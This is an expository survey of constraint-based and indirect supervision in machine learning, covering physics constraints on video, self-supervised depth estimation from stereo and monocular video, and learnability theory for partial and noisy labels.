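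The printed equation omits a factor of ½ from the acceleration term, which should be ½at² for an object with constant acceleration a. Without the factor, the parabola has twice the correct curvature, and the network learns heights in units of half a meter. This change of units does not affect the correlation that Stewart and Ermon used to evaluate the network.

They held out 25 throws for testing and marked the pillow's height in pixels by hand. The network's outputs had a correlation of 90.1% with these heights, compared with 94.5% for the same kind of network trained on labels and an expected 12.1% for random outputs. The supervised network had a somewhat easier task because it predicted heights in pixels. The constraint concerns real heights, so the network trained with it had to compensate for the pillow's distance from the camera.

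### Which wrong heights have a low loss

Suppose a network multiplies the correct heights by a factor λ. With the printed equation, its loss over five frames is 0.784 × |1 − λ|.

| Output | Loss over five frames |
|---|---|
| Correct height | 0 |
| Correct height plus 3 | 0 |
| Half the correct height | 0.39 |
| The same number for every frame | 0.78 |
| Correct height with its sign reversed | 1.57 |

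A constant output has no curvature, and a rescaled output has the wrong curvature, so the known value of gravity excludes both. An output with a constant added to every height still satisfies the equation, because the equation does not specify which height counts as zero. Stewart and Ermon report that the constraint and ordinary regularization were enough to recover the heights up to this constant.

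The loss also ignores any straight line in time that is added to the outputs. The network cannot add one directly, because it sees a single frame and does not know when in the throw it occurred. But the pillow's sideways position changes at a nearly constant rate, so it is itself a straight line in time. A network that outputs

height + k × sideways position

therefore has a loss of zero on every throw, for any k. Stewart and Ermon do not discuss this wrong model. The high correlation suggests that their network mostly avoided it, but the constraint cannot be the reason. In an earlier version of the paper, Stewart and Ermon write that, with luck, the wrong solutions will be "too strange to converge to in practice". A mixture of height and sideways position is not especially strange, so the network's design or the way it was trained must have favored height.

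### The walking man

For the walking man, Stewart and Ermon dropped the gravity term and required a constant velocity. If y is the correct position, λy + C also has a constant velocity for any λ and C. When λ = 0, the output is constant, and training always converged to a constant output until they added terms for spread and range.

The complete loss starts with the distance of the outputs from the best-fitting straight line. It subtracts 0.6 times the outputs' standard deviation, which rewards spread, and adds 0.8 times the distance by which the highest and lowest outputs fall outside the range from 0 to 10. The table shows this loss for five possible sets of outputs.

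| Outputs for five frames | Distance from line | Spread term | Range term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 0 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 0 | −2.12 | 0 | −2.12 |
| −2.5, 1.25, 5, 8.75, 12.5 | 0 | −3.18 | 4.00 | 0.82 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | −2.94 | 0 | 7.06 |

The total loss is lowest for a steady movement across the whole permitted range. Jumping from one end to the other would increase the spread, but the penalty for breaking the constant-velocity constraint would far outweigh that gain. Moving from 10 down to 0 gives the same total as moving from 0 up to 10, so the loss does not determine which side of the image has the higher numbers.

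Stewart and Ermon used 507 images from 11 walks in six scenes, training on the first half of each walk and testing on the second. The predictions of the network trained with the constraint had a 95.4% correlation with the correct positions, compared with 80.5% for the same network trained on labels. The supervised network scored 99.8% on its training data, and they attribute its poor test result to overfitting the 11 walks. They would expect a well-trained supervised network to have a nearly perfect correlation, so the result does not show that the constraint is better than labels.

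The 95.4% correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because the evaluation uses the best scale and offset for each walk separately. A network could use a different scale and offset for positions in each scene, or even reverse their direction, without lowering its score. Random numbers reach an average correlation of 45% over five predictions under this procedure.

### Peach implies Mario

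The third experiment used a logical rule. Each image contained up to four video-game characters (Peach, Mario, Yoshi and Bowser), and Mario was present whenever Peach was. Stewart and Ermon trained one network to detect Peach and another to detect Mario, with a penalty whenever the first answered yes and the second answered no. To exclude degenerate solutions such as always answering yes, they added three terms:

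- Reflection: a network's answer should not change when the image is flipped at random. This encourages it to detect whether a character is present instead of where it is.
- Spread: each network's probability of answering yes should vary across a batch of 16 images.
- Entropy: the three pairs of answers that the rule permits should all occur, ideally in about a third of the images each.

The formula for the entropy term seems to contain a misprint. The two 1/3s in it cancel, leaving a term that pulls every prediction toward the current shares instead of equal ones.

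When Stewart and Ermon removed any one of the three terms, learning failed. Even with all three, some wrong answers gave the same loss as the correct ones. There are six ways to match the three kinds of image with the three permitted pairs of answers, and all of them satisfy the rule. The table shows the correct match and two others, with the answer for Peach first.

| Image contains | Correct answers | Mario wrong when Peach is absent | Detecting absence |
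|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no, no | no, yes | yes, yes |
| Mario only | no, yes | no, no | no, yes |
| Both | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, no |

Stewart and Ermon identified the false solution in the third column and changed the networks to exclude it. Each network reduces the image to a 7 × 7 grid, selects the cell with the highest average activation, and computes its answer from that cell alone. If the Peach network's answer is yes, the Mario network cannot select a cell within two spaces of the one the Peach network selected. The false Mario answer is yes when both characters are present or both are absent, so computing it requires information about both, and one cell usually shows only one character.

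The last column follows because "Peach implies Mario" is equivalent to "no Mario implies no Peach". The Peach network could therefore detect the absence of Mario, and the Mario network could detect the absence of Peach. The one-cell restriction does not clearly rule this out, because a network could answer yes whenever its chosen cell shows something other than the character. Stewart and Ermon do not mention this solution. Their networks learned the correct solution and described the test images correctly, perhaps because detecting a character is easier than detecting its absence.

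### How much knowledge replaced the labels

The three experiments needed increasing amounts of knowledge besides the main constraint.

| Experiment | Main constraint | Additional knowledge | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | Known acceleration | Ordinary regularization only | 25 throws |
| Walking man | Constant velocity | Outputs vary and stay within a range | Second halves of 11 walks |
| Characters | Peach implies Mario | Flipping changes nothing; answers vary; permitted pairs are about equally common; one small region identifies a character; the two characters are in different places | 128 images |

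Stewart and Ermon describe the design of the loss as a form of supervision. Some of the added terms are general, such as the requirement that outputs vary, but others are facts about the particular images. The assumption about equally common pairs is similar to a known class proportion. Designing such terms may also require looking at correct answers. Someone has to compare a detector's outputs with some images to discover that it is wrong only when Peach is absent, which amounts to labeling those images informally.

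The tests were also small and simple. Each of the first two experiments tracked one moving object, and the walking test used the same walks the network had trained on. The results show that constraints can train a network from raw pixels, but they provide little evidence about scenes with many objects or moving cameras. Later work on depth estimation used another physical constraint, geometric consistency between views, on much larger collections of video.

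### Learning the constraint from example outputs

Some constraints are hard to write as formulas. Most people recognize a plausible human pose, for example, but few could define one mathematically. In *Adversarial Constraint Learning for Structured Prediction*, Ren, Stewart and colleagues (2018) therefore learned the constraint from examples of correct outputs. The examples are not paired with particular images, as labels usually are, so they can come from a simulator or from recordings of other people.

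The method trains two networks against each other. The main network f turns video frames x into outputs, while a second network D, the discriminator, learns to give example outputs y higher scores than those of f. Training looks for the f that minimizes, and the D that maximizes,

average of D(y) − average of D(f(x))

The main network can reduce this difference only by producing outputs that resemble the examples. It processes each frame separately, so it cannot memorize a plausible sequence and ignore the video.

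Ren and colleagues first tracked a pendulum in a YouTube video of 170 frames. They saw that a full swing took about 12 frames and wrote a simulator that produced regular swings with a fixed amplitude and periods of 10 to 14 frames. The outputs of the model trained without labels had a correlation of 96.3% with the ball's position in 34 test frames. A constraint written by hand gave 96.6%.

Matching the examples partly serves the same purpose as sufficiency terms, because it rules out constant outputs, which do not resemble a swing, and rescaled outputs, which have the wrong amplitude. However, a mirror image of a regular swing is also a regular swing, so the examples do not determine which direction should be positive.

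The second task was to locate the hips, knees and feet of people doing a side kick. Ren and colleagues simulated the legs as an expanding trapezoid. Without labels, the network found the right shape but shifted all the joints by a constant amount, because the shifted poses were just as plausible. A few labels corrected the shift. The table gives the percentage of joints located to within a tenth of the body's height or width (whichever was larger), averaged over the six joints. Each labeled group contains 14 to 17 frames.

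| Labeled groups (of 28) | Labels only | Labels and learned constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65.7 |
| 1 | 52.3 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 74.6 | 85.1 |
| 7 | 84.3 | 89.6 |
| 28 | 93.5 | 95.4 |

One labeled group was not enough to train a good network by itself, but it supplied the information about position that the constraint lacked.

### Laws with unknown constants

Newer methods often take the form of a physical law as given and use video to estimate a constant in it, such as the length of a pendulum. *Learning Physics From Video* (Castañeda Garcia, van Gemert and colleagues, 2024) estimated such constants from single videos without labels and without training the network to reproduce the frames.

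Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics from Video*, use a similar approach for motions that follow

z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0

where z is the position, z′ its velocity and z″ its acceleration. The network's output and the two constants γ₁ and γ₀ are learned together. An output of zero for every frame satisfies the equation with any constants, so Wang and colleagues add a penalty when the standard deviation of the outputs falls below a set level. For a simulated pendulum with γ₀ = 4.00, they estimated 4.00 with this term and approximately 0 without it.

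They also tested the method on videos of real pendulums. PAIG and NIRPI are older methods that learn to reproduce the video frames. The table gives the estimated lengths in meters, averaged over five clips of each pendulum.

| Method | True length 0.45 | True length 0.90 | True length 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIG | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| NIRPI | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Castañeda Garcia and colleagues | 0.51 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
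| Wang and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.60 |

PAIG gave the same answer for every pendulum, which happened to be fairly close for one. NIRPI's average estimate for the 0.90-meter pendulum was the closest, but its estimates varied widely between clips. Root-mean-square error also counts this variation, and Wang and colleagues had the lowest for all three lengths, although their average estimates were 7% to 11% too long.

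Measured constants are necessary to detect such failures. In *IRIS*, Khanbayov, Barhdadi and colleagues (2026) recorded 240 videos of eight kinds of motion, including dropped balls and colliding pendulums, and measured the physical constants. When they tested Castañeda Garcia and colleagues' program on these videos, they found an error that prevented training from adjusting the constants. It is unclear how much the error affected the earlier pendulum results.

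Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart of the pillow experiment in *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video*. They filmed a falling ball from the side and required its acceleration to be constant, without specifying the value. At each training step, the program fits a starting position and velocity for each clip and a single acceleration for all clips. A constant output satisfies this constraint because its acceleration is zero. The known value of gravity ruled out this solution in the pillow experiment, but here the loss needs another term that penalizes outputs that vary too little.

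We can show what the constraint determines if the output depends only on the ball's height. Let z be the distance fallen, v the ball's velocity and f(z) the output, with the same function f in every video. The output's acceleration is

f″(z)v² + f′(z)g

and the constraint requires it to equal some constant A. If two clips show the ball passing the same height at different speeds v₁ and v₂, subtracting one equation from the other gives

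f″(z)(v₁² − v₂²) = 0

and therefore f″(z) = 0. If this is true at every height in some range, f is a straight line there, so the output is the height multiplied by an unknown scale plus an unknown offset. Dropping the ball from several heights provides the different speeds. Wang and colleagues prove a more general result for laws that include friction proportional to velocity, which requires three different velocities at each position.

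In earlier experiments, they simulated three clips of a heavily damped pendulum whose two constants were both 4. The estimates were 4.02 and 4.04 when the clips showed the same positions at different velocities, but 2.35 and 2.76 when the clips lacked this variety.

The proof for the falling ball assumes that the output depends on height alone, which rules out the mixture of height and sideways position. In practice, Wang and colleagues added a term that penalizes changes in the output when the image shifts horizontally. They trained on six clips at a time, and over 25 runs the estimate of gravity averaged 9.37 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.77. To convert the outputs to meters, they needed tracked ball positions from eight reference videos and the ball's diameter. They also chose the training clips and one setting while working with the same data, so accuracy on new recordings could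 be lower.

Filming from above gave an estimate of 10.15 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.03 that reflects only different starting points for the network. With other sets of training clips and starting values for the law, the average estimates ranged from 8.7 to 10.7 m/s².

### Constant acceleration in generated videos

The same constraint can train a model that produces videos. In Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, the model is Open-Sora, which the researchers first trained on simulated clips of objects falling, flying and sliding. A separate program then estimates the velocity vₜ at each point of a generated video, and further training penalizes the size of

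vₜ₊₁ − 2vₜ + vₜ₋₁

which is zero when the acceleration is constant. It is also zero when nothing moves. With this penalty alone, the model learned to make objects disappear, much as the walking-man network had learned to output a constant. Le and colleagues prevented this with a second term, which compares the appearance of each generated video with a simulation. The table gives errors relative to the correct simulated motion.

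| Further training | Position error | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 |
| Appearance only | 0.111 | 0.279 | 3.33 |
| Constant acceleration only | 0.106 | 0.274 | 2.53 |
| Both | 0.096 | 0.263 | 3.04 |

The model trained only on constant acceleration had the lowest acceleration error, even though it made objects vanish. Adding the appearance term increased this error but improved the positions and velocities. For faster throws, higher drops and steeper ramps than those in training, using both terms reduced the velocity error from 0.423 to 0.382. The appearance term guards against the degenerate solution by using simulated videos that show what the correct result looks like, so it is close to a label.

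## Estimating depth from the geometry of moving cameras

Two pictures of the same scene from different positions also constrain each other. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift further across the image than distant ones. A network can use this to learn to estimate depth, the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows, without any measured distances. It needs the second picture only during training, and afterward estimates depth from a single image.

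Measured depth is expensive to collect. KITTI, the data set used in most of the experiments below, comes from a car with a laser scanner and a pair of cameras, and the laser measures depth for less than 5% of the pixels.

### Redrawing one view from the other

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised CNN for Single View Depth Estimation*, trained a network on stereo pairs, which are pictures taken at the same moment by two cameras side by side. The distance between the cameras is the baseline. A point appears further to the left in the right-hand picture, and the size of this shift in pixels is its disparity:

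depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels and the baseline is 0.5 m, so their product is 350. The pixel in column 400 of the left image shows a tree 10 m away. Its disparity is 350/10 = 35 pixels, so the same point on the tree is in column 365 of the right image. If the network predicts a depth of 14 m, the computed disparity is 25 pixels, and the program copies the color from column 375, which may show the sky beside the tree. Doing this for every pixel redraws the left image from the right one. The loss is the difference between the redrawn image and the real one.

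Most disparities are not whole numbers, so later systems blend neighboring pixels. A disparity of 25.4 leads to column 374.6, whose color is 40% that of column 374 and 60% that of column 375. The blended color changes gradually with the predicted depth, which provides a gradient for training.

Zhou, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Depth and Ego-Motion from Video*, replaced the stereo pair with neighboring frames from one moving camera. The camera's movement is then unknown, so a second network predicts it, and both networks train on the same loss. The position pₛ in the other frame that corresponds to pixel p is

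pₛ ~ K T D(p) K⁻¹ p

The formula works from right to left:

1. K contains the camera's focal length and image center, and K⁻¹p is the direction from the camera through pixel p.
2. Multiplying by the predicted depth D(p) gives the position of a point in space.
3. T, the predicted rotation and translation, converts this position to the coordinates of the camera in the other frame.
4. K projects the point into that frame. The sign ~ means that the result still has to be divided by its third coordinate to give a column and a row.

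For a stereo pair, T is a known sideways shift, and the formula reduces to subtracting the disparity.

Zhou and colleagues note that this loss assumes nothing in the scene moves, every point is visible in both frames, and surfaces look the same from both positions. Even when all three assumptions are true, many wrong depths can produce the correct image.

### Unknown scale

If a camera moves 0.5 m sideways, a point 10 m away shifts by 35 pixels. If it moves 1 m, a point 20 m away also shifts by 35 pixels. Doubling every depth and the camera's translation therefore produces the same images, so video from one camera, however long, cannot determine the true scale. Images from a stereo pair with a known baseline can.

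The unknown scale also makes it possible to reduce a penalty on differences between neighboring inverse depths by shrinking all of them. The comparison of views does not penalize this if the estimated camera translation changes to match. Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, therefore divide the inverse depths in each image by their average before applying such a penalty.

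Other knowledge about the scene can replace the baseline. *MonoPP*, for example, gets metric scale in driving scenes from planar-parallax geometry, which describes how points move in the image relative to a flat surface such as a road.

### Blank walls and hidden surfaces

Suppose the pixel in column 400 shows a white wall, and columns 350 to 380 of the right image are all the same white. Any disparity from 20 to 50 gives a perfect match, so the depth could be anything from 7 to 17.5 m. Garg and colleagues added a smoothness term that penalizes differences in disparity between neighboring pixels. This term fills in the wall's depth from its edges, where the match is clear, but also blurs object boundaries.

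Godard, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2016), in *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency*, reduced this blurring by multiplying the penalty by

exp(−|change in color|)

so that a jump in depth costs less where the color also changes. They showed why some smoothness term is necessary by training their network with the image-drawing method of an earlier system, Deep3D. It redrew plausible images, but its depths were wrong by 41.2% on average. Adding a smoothness term reduced the error to 15.1%.

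Their own network also predicts a second disparity map, for the right image, although it sees only the left one. In the tree example, the left map should give column 400 a disparity of 35, and the right map should give column 365 the same value. A left-right consistency term penalizes any difference between the two values. Identical constant maps would satisfy this term, as constant outputs satisfied the walking-man constraint, but the image redrawn from them would be poor. The term only lowered the average error on the standard KITTI test from 15.2% to 14.8%, but it visibly improved the edges of objects.

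Some points are visible in one frame but hidden in the next. Even with the correct depth, the point's pixel gets the color of whatever is in front of it, so the loss penalizes a correct prediction. Monodepth2, a 2018 system by Godard and colleagues, compares each frame with both the previous and the next one and counts only the smaller difference for each pixel, because a point hidden in one is often visible in the other.

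### Cars that seem infinitely far away

If a car ahead moves at the same speed as the camera, its image hardly changes between frames. In a static scene, only a point infinitely far away would behave like this, and networks trained on driving video produce holes of infinite depth where such cars should be.

Other speeds cause smaller errors. Suppose the camera moves forward by t between two frames, and a car at distance Z moves forward by v. A stationary object would produce the same image motion at a distance of

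Z · t / (t − v)

The table shows this distance for a car that is really 20 m away.

| Movement of the car | Distance that fits the images |
|---|---|
| Toward the camera at the camera's speed | 10 m |
| Parked | 20 m |
| Forward at half the camera's speed | 40 m |
| Forward at 90% of the camera's speed | 200 m |
| Forward at the camera's speed | infinite |

Zhou and colleagues had a network predict a weight for each pixel, so that training could ignore the parts of the scene that broke the assumptions. Setting all the weights to zero would eliminate the loss, so they added a term that pulls the weights toward 1. The weights reduced the average error from 22.1% to 20.8%. In Monodepth2, however, a reimplementation worked slightly worse than training without the weights.

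Monodepth2 uses a simpler rule that keeps a pixel in the loss only if the redrawn frame matches it better than the unchanged neighboring frame does. If a car moves with the camera, the unchanged frame already matches, so the rule drops the car's pixels. It also drops entire frames recorded while the camera car waits at a traffic light. The network then has to estimate the depth of moving cars from what it has learned about other cars, such as parked ones.

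The mask does not solve the problem for a car moving at half the camera's speed, because the car's image changes between frames and a depth of 40 m explains the change.

### Results on driving data

The table gives the average relative error on KITTI, which is the difference between predicted and measured depth divided by the measured depth. All the systems were trained without measured depths.

| System | Training images | Error | Rescaled with true depths? |
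|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2016 | Stereo | 16.9% (up to 50 m) | No |
| Godard and colleagues, 2016 | Stereo | 14.8% | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2017 | Video | 20.8% | Yes, each image |
| Monodepth2, 2018 | Video | 11.5% | Yes, each image |
| Monodepth2, 2018 | Stereo | 10.9% | No |
| Monodepth2, 2018 | Both | 10.6% | No |

For comparison, a well-known 2014 network trained on laser depths had an error of 20.3%, and the best supervised network in Godard and colleagues' 2018 comparison had an error of 7.2%.

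Systems that learn only from video cannot give depths in meters. To score them, researchers multiply each predicted depth map by the ratio of the image's median true depth to its median predicted depth. This correction uses one true value per image, which is not required to score the stereo systems. It also hides differences in scale between images, just as the scoring of the walking-man network hid them between walks.

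Without its mask, Monodepth2 had an error of 12.0% on video instead of 11.5%. The difference is small partly because the usual training set excludes frames in which the camera stands still. When Godard and colleagues put those frames back, the full system's error rose only to 11.6%, while the error of a baseline without their improvements rose from 14.0% to 14.6%.

Monodepth2 also benefited from labels for another task, because it started from a network trained to classify ImageNet's hand-labeled photographs. Starting from random weights instead raised its error on video from 11.5% to 13.2%.

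A known baseline fixes the scale only for the cameras used in training. When Godard and colleagues trained their 2016 network on stereo pairs from Cityscapes, another driving data set, and tested it on KITTI, the error was 69.9%. They attribute this mainly to the different camera calibration. Zhou and colleagues' video network had an error of 26.7% after the same change of data set, probably in part because rescaling removed any error in the overall scale.

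### Label-free depth in 2025 and 2026

Progress on KITTI has slowed. Several label-free methods from 2025 have errors between 9.5% and 10%, and *Towards Robust Driving Perception* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 9.3%, again after rescaling each image.

FlexDepth finds moving objects by comparing its network's predictions early and late in training, since predictions for moving objects change more. A second round of training leaves these regions out of the comparison between views and strongly penalizes vertical changes in depth within them. This presumably gives a car a depth close to that of the road beneath it. The second round reduced the error from 10.0% to 9.3% on KITTI and from 11.6% to 8.6% on Cityscapes, which has more traffic. On KITTI, the error is still 15.9% for moving objects, compared with 8.9% for the background. FlexDepth trains on unlabeled video, but part of its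 network starts from weights learned from labeled object outlines.

The main alternative is a large model trained on explicit depths. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such models are trained on a combination of laser and depth-camera measurements, computer-generated scenes with exact depths, and photographs whose depths another model has estimated. One such model, Depth Anything V2, used 62 million images.

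The two approaches need to be compared using the same scoring method. Evaluations of large models often fit a scale and a shift to the true values of each image, and use a denser, corrected set of true depths. Under these rules, the error of FlexDepth falls from 9.3% to 6.3% with the same predictions. Depth Anything V2 has an error of 7.0%, although it places slightly more pixels within 25% of the true depth (95.6% compared with 95.2%). FlexDepth had trained on KITTI images and Depth Anything V2 had not, so the result shows the value of unlabeled video from the place where a system will operate. It does not show that label-free training is better in general. In Liu and colleagues' tests on KITTI, the newer MoGe-2 had an error of 4.8%, about half that of Depth Anything V2 in the same tests.

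Label-free methods have had more difficulty learning from varied data. In *Learning to Discriminate Scene Structures Makes Self-Supervised Depth Learning Scalable*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained four earlier methods on a mixture of three driving data sets and one of indoor scenes. Most of their scores got worse, and one method's indoor error rose from 15.1% to 33.1%. Zhang and colleagues found that these networks rely on the typical layout of their training scenes, so a network trained on roads tends to predict a road-like vanishing point indoors. This reliance compensates for the weak training signal on one kind of scene but conflicts with what is required for another.

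Their system, MaSS, adds a term that gives similar internal representations to images with similar distributions of predicted depth. It also uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. Mixed training reduced MaSS's indoor error from 10.9% to 10.4%. The next table compares MaSS with two models trained on explicit depths, using data sets that MaSS was not trained on.

| Test data | MaSS | Depth Anything V2 | Marigold |
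|---|---|---|---|
| DrivingStereo (driving) | 10.0% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 10.3% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Waymo (driving) | 12.3% | 8.4% | 12.8% |
| iBims-1 (indoor) | 10.7% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| SUN RGB-D (indoor) | 12.7% | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| 7-Scenes (indoor) | 12.0% | 7.4% | 8.6% |

MaSS is competitive on roads but clearly behind indoors. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which fits only a scale to MaSS's predictions but both a scale and a shift to those of the other two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the simple layouts of these indoor scenes favor models trained on many measured rooms. Blank walls may also contribute, since comparing views reveals little about them.

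MaSS used 150,000 training images. Adding 50,000 images of computer-generated scenes reduced its error from 10.4% to 8.7% on DIML, a data set unlike those it had trained on, but had little effect on most of the other data sets. Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether label-free training would keep improving with tens of millions of images.

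## When constraints are enough to identify the right model

Learning theorists have worked out conditions under which indirect supervision determines a classifier. In their theorems, the learner receives something that depends on the correct labels, such as a noisy label, a count or a list of possible labels, but never sees the correct labels themselves.

### Candidate labels

In partial-label learning, every training example comes with a set of candidate labels that includes the correct one. Cour, Sapp and Taskar studied this problem in *Learning from Partial Labels* (2011) to name faces in television series. A screenplay shows which characters are in a scene but not which face belongs to whom, so the candidate labels for each face are the names of all the characters in the scene.

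If a classifier chooses a name outside the candidate set, we can see that it is wrong. If it chooses a wrong name inside the set, we cannot. The ambiguity degree ε limits how often the second case occurs. It is the highest probability, for any input x with correct label y, that a particular wrong label z is among the candidates:

ε = max P(z is a candidate | x, y)

Suppose the classifier gives a face the wrong name z. This name is in the candidate set with probability at most ε, so the error is visible with probability at least 1 − ε. Averaging over all faces gives

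visible error rate ≥ (1 − ε) × true error rate

and therefore

true error rate ≤ visible error rate / (1 − ε)

If a classifier chooses a name outside the set for 4% of faces, its true error rate is between 4% and 5% when the ambiguity degree is 0.2, but could be as high as 40% when the degree is 0.9.

At a degree of 1, the bound no longer limits the error. Suppose Anna and Ben always appear in the same scenes, so each candidate set contains both names or neither. One classifier names them correctly and another swaps them. Whenever one chooses a name in the set, so does the other, so we can't tell which is right, however many scenes we have.

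The variety of the sets matters more than their size. The degree is 0.2 if each face has two wrong candidates chosen at random from ten, but 1 if each face has a single wrong candidate that is always the same name. Because the degree is a maximum, a few unusual faces can also bring it close to 1. Cour and colleagues show that we can leave out such cases when calculating ε if we add their total probability to the bound. On 16 episodes of the series *Lost*, their classifier had an error rate of 6% with eight characters and 13% with 32.

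### How many examples are needed

A higher ambiguity degree also means that training needs more examples. Suppose the ambiguity degree is 0.9 and a classifier is wrong on 10% of faces. Its chance of making no visible error on one face can be as high as 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, so its chance of making none across 500 faces can be as high as about 0.7%. With correct labels, the chance falls to about 0.7% after only 47 faces.

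Training has to rule out many wrong classifiers at once. Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, prove that a sufficient number of examples is roughly proportional to 1/θ, where

θ = log(2 / (1 + ε))

The table shows how this factor grows, ignoring a logarithmic term.

| Ambiguity degree | Examples needed, relative to correct labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
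| 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 138 |

A degree below 1 is sufficient for learning but not necessary, because the set of available models can also rule out wrong answers. If "Ben" is a candidate for every picture of Anna, the degree is 1, but the ambiguity does no harm if no available model would ever call Anna "Ben". Liu and Dietterich therefore give a more general condition, that the ratio of visible to true error must stay above some positive number for every wrong model. They also prove that learning can fail if any wrong model has no visible errors.

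When several faces share a caption, we can check the condition without labels. For any two people, each must appear in some captions that don't name the other. The guarantee assumes that a face's appearance depends only on whose face it is, not on who else is in the picture.

The images of Peach and Mario fail this test, since Mario is present whenever Peach is. Even if every image had a caption listing its characters, a classifier that called both characters Mario would always choose a name from the caption. Requiring each name in the caption to belong to at least one face, like the at-least-one rule for relations, would rule out this classifier.

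### Signals with known probabilities

A candidate set is one kind of signal, and an annotator's answer is another. For any signal o, we can write the probabilities P(o|y) as a matrix with one column for each correct label y. The table shows these probabilities for two annotators who label photographs of cats, dogs and wolves. The second annotator cannot tell dogs from wolves.

| Answer | First annotator: cat | Dog | Wolf | Second annotator: cat | Dog | Wolf |
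|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Dog" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| "Wolf" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If p contains the true shares of the three animals and q the shares of the three answers, then q = Sp, where S is the matrix. For the first annotator, each answer's share is 0.1 plus 0.7 times the true share. If the answers are 45% cat, 31% dog and 24% wolf, then 50% of the animals are cats, 30% are dogs and 20% are wolves. This solution is unique because S has full column rank, meaning no column is a weighted sum of the others.

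For the same photographs, the second annotator's answers would be 45% cat, 27.5% dog and 27.5% wolf. We can still calculate that half of the animals are cats, but the other half could be all dogs, all wolves or any mixture, because the columns for dogs and wolves are identical.

Complete data may also fail to correct the driving system that classifies pedestrians as red lights, because the correct action for both is to stop, which makes their columns identical.

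Full column rank is more than we need if each input has only one possible label. Wang, Ning and Roth (2020), in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals*, give the example of three classes and a signal with two values:

| Signal | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| No | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The column for B is the average of the other two. If half of the signals are "yes", the inputs could all be in class B, or half could be in A and half in C. But if we know that inputs of a certain kind all belong to the same class, and half of their signals are "yes", that class must be B. We can then identify the class as long as the columns differ.

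### Separation when the probabilities are uncertain

In practice we rarely know P(o|y) exactly, so Wang and colleagues consider every P(o|y) that the learner believes possible. Each class has a set of possible signal distributions instead of just one. The classes are separated if the KL divergence between any distribution from one class's set and any distribution from another's exceeds some fixed positive number.

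Suppose an annotator chooses between A and B and is wrong at most 30% of the time. Examples of A then get the answer "A" at least 70% of the time, and examples of B get it at most 30% of the time. The smallest KL divergence between the two sets of possible answer distributions, one for each class, is 0.34. If the annotator could be wrong up to 45% of the time, it would be only 0.02, which makes the guarantee on the classifier's error much weaker. If any error rate were possible, the sets would overlap completely, because an annotator who is wrong 90% of the time gives the same answers as one who is right 90% of the time on examples with the classes swapped.

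Separation can also hold when candidate sets sometimes omit the correct label. It holds if, for every input, the correct label is in the set more often than any particular wrong one, by at least some fixed margin. Under the same condition, a learner can treat noisy labels as correct and still find the right classifier, given enough data and a model class that contains it.

Adding a second signal does not always help. Wang and colleagues study examples that each have a signal from only one of two sources. If the learner knows of no relation between the sources, combining them can separate two classes only if one of the sources already does. Combining them can even lose information. Suppose one annotator is always right about a yes-or-no question and another is always wrong. Either one's answers reveal the correct label if we know which annotator gave them. If we mix equal numbers of answers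 from both without recording their source, half of the answers are "yes" whether the correct label is yes or no.

A known relation between the sources can separate classes that neither source separates alone. If we know only that the first annotator makes fewer errors than the second, their error rates could be 10% and 20%, but not 90% and 80%, the rates we would get by swapping the classes. The same knowledge would let us choose the right one of the two possible sets of accuracies when a label model combines labeling functions.

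### Estimation from moments

Even when the signals determine the right model, the learner still has to find it. *Learning from Indirect Observations* (2019) describes one approach, which is to choose the model that maximizes the likelihood of the observed signals. The model predicts the hidden label y, and P(o|y) converts this into a prediction of the signal o. However, the likelihood may have several local maxima, and it can be slow to compute when a signal depends on many labels.

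Raghunathan, Frostig and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Indirect Supervision with Linear Moments*, avoid both problems for some kinds of signal. They first solve linear equations for the averages that ordinary training would compute from labels, then fit the model to these averages. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no false maxima. The mean-map estimator for label proportions works similarly.

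One application is a survey method called randomized response. To protect their privacy, people answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 0.2 and otherwise choose an answer at random. If p is the true share of "yes", the expected share of reported "yes" answers is

0.2p + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.2p

A reported share of 46% therefore means that p is 30%. The privacy makes the estimate less precise, because an error of one percentage point in the reported share changes the estimate by five points. If the true answers are evenly split, the survey needs 25 times as many people as one with truthful answers for the same precision.

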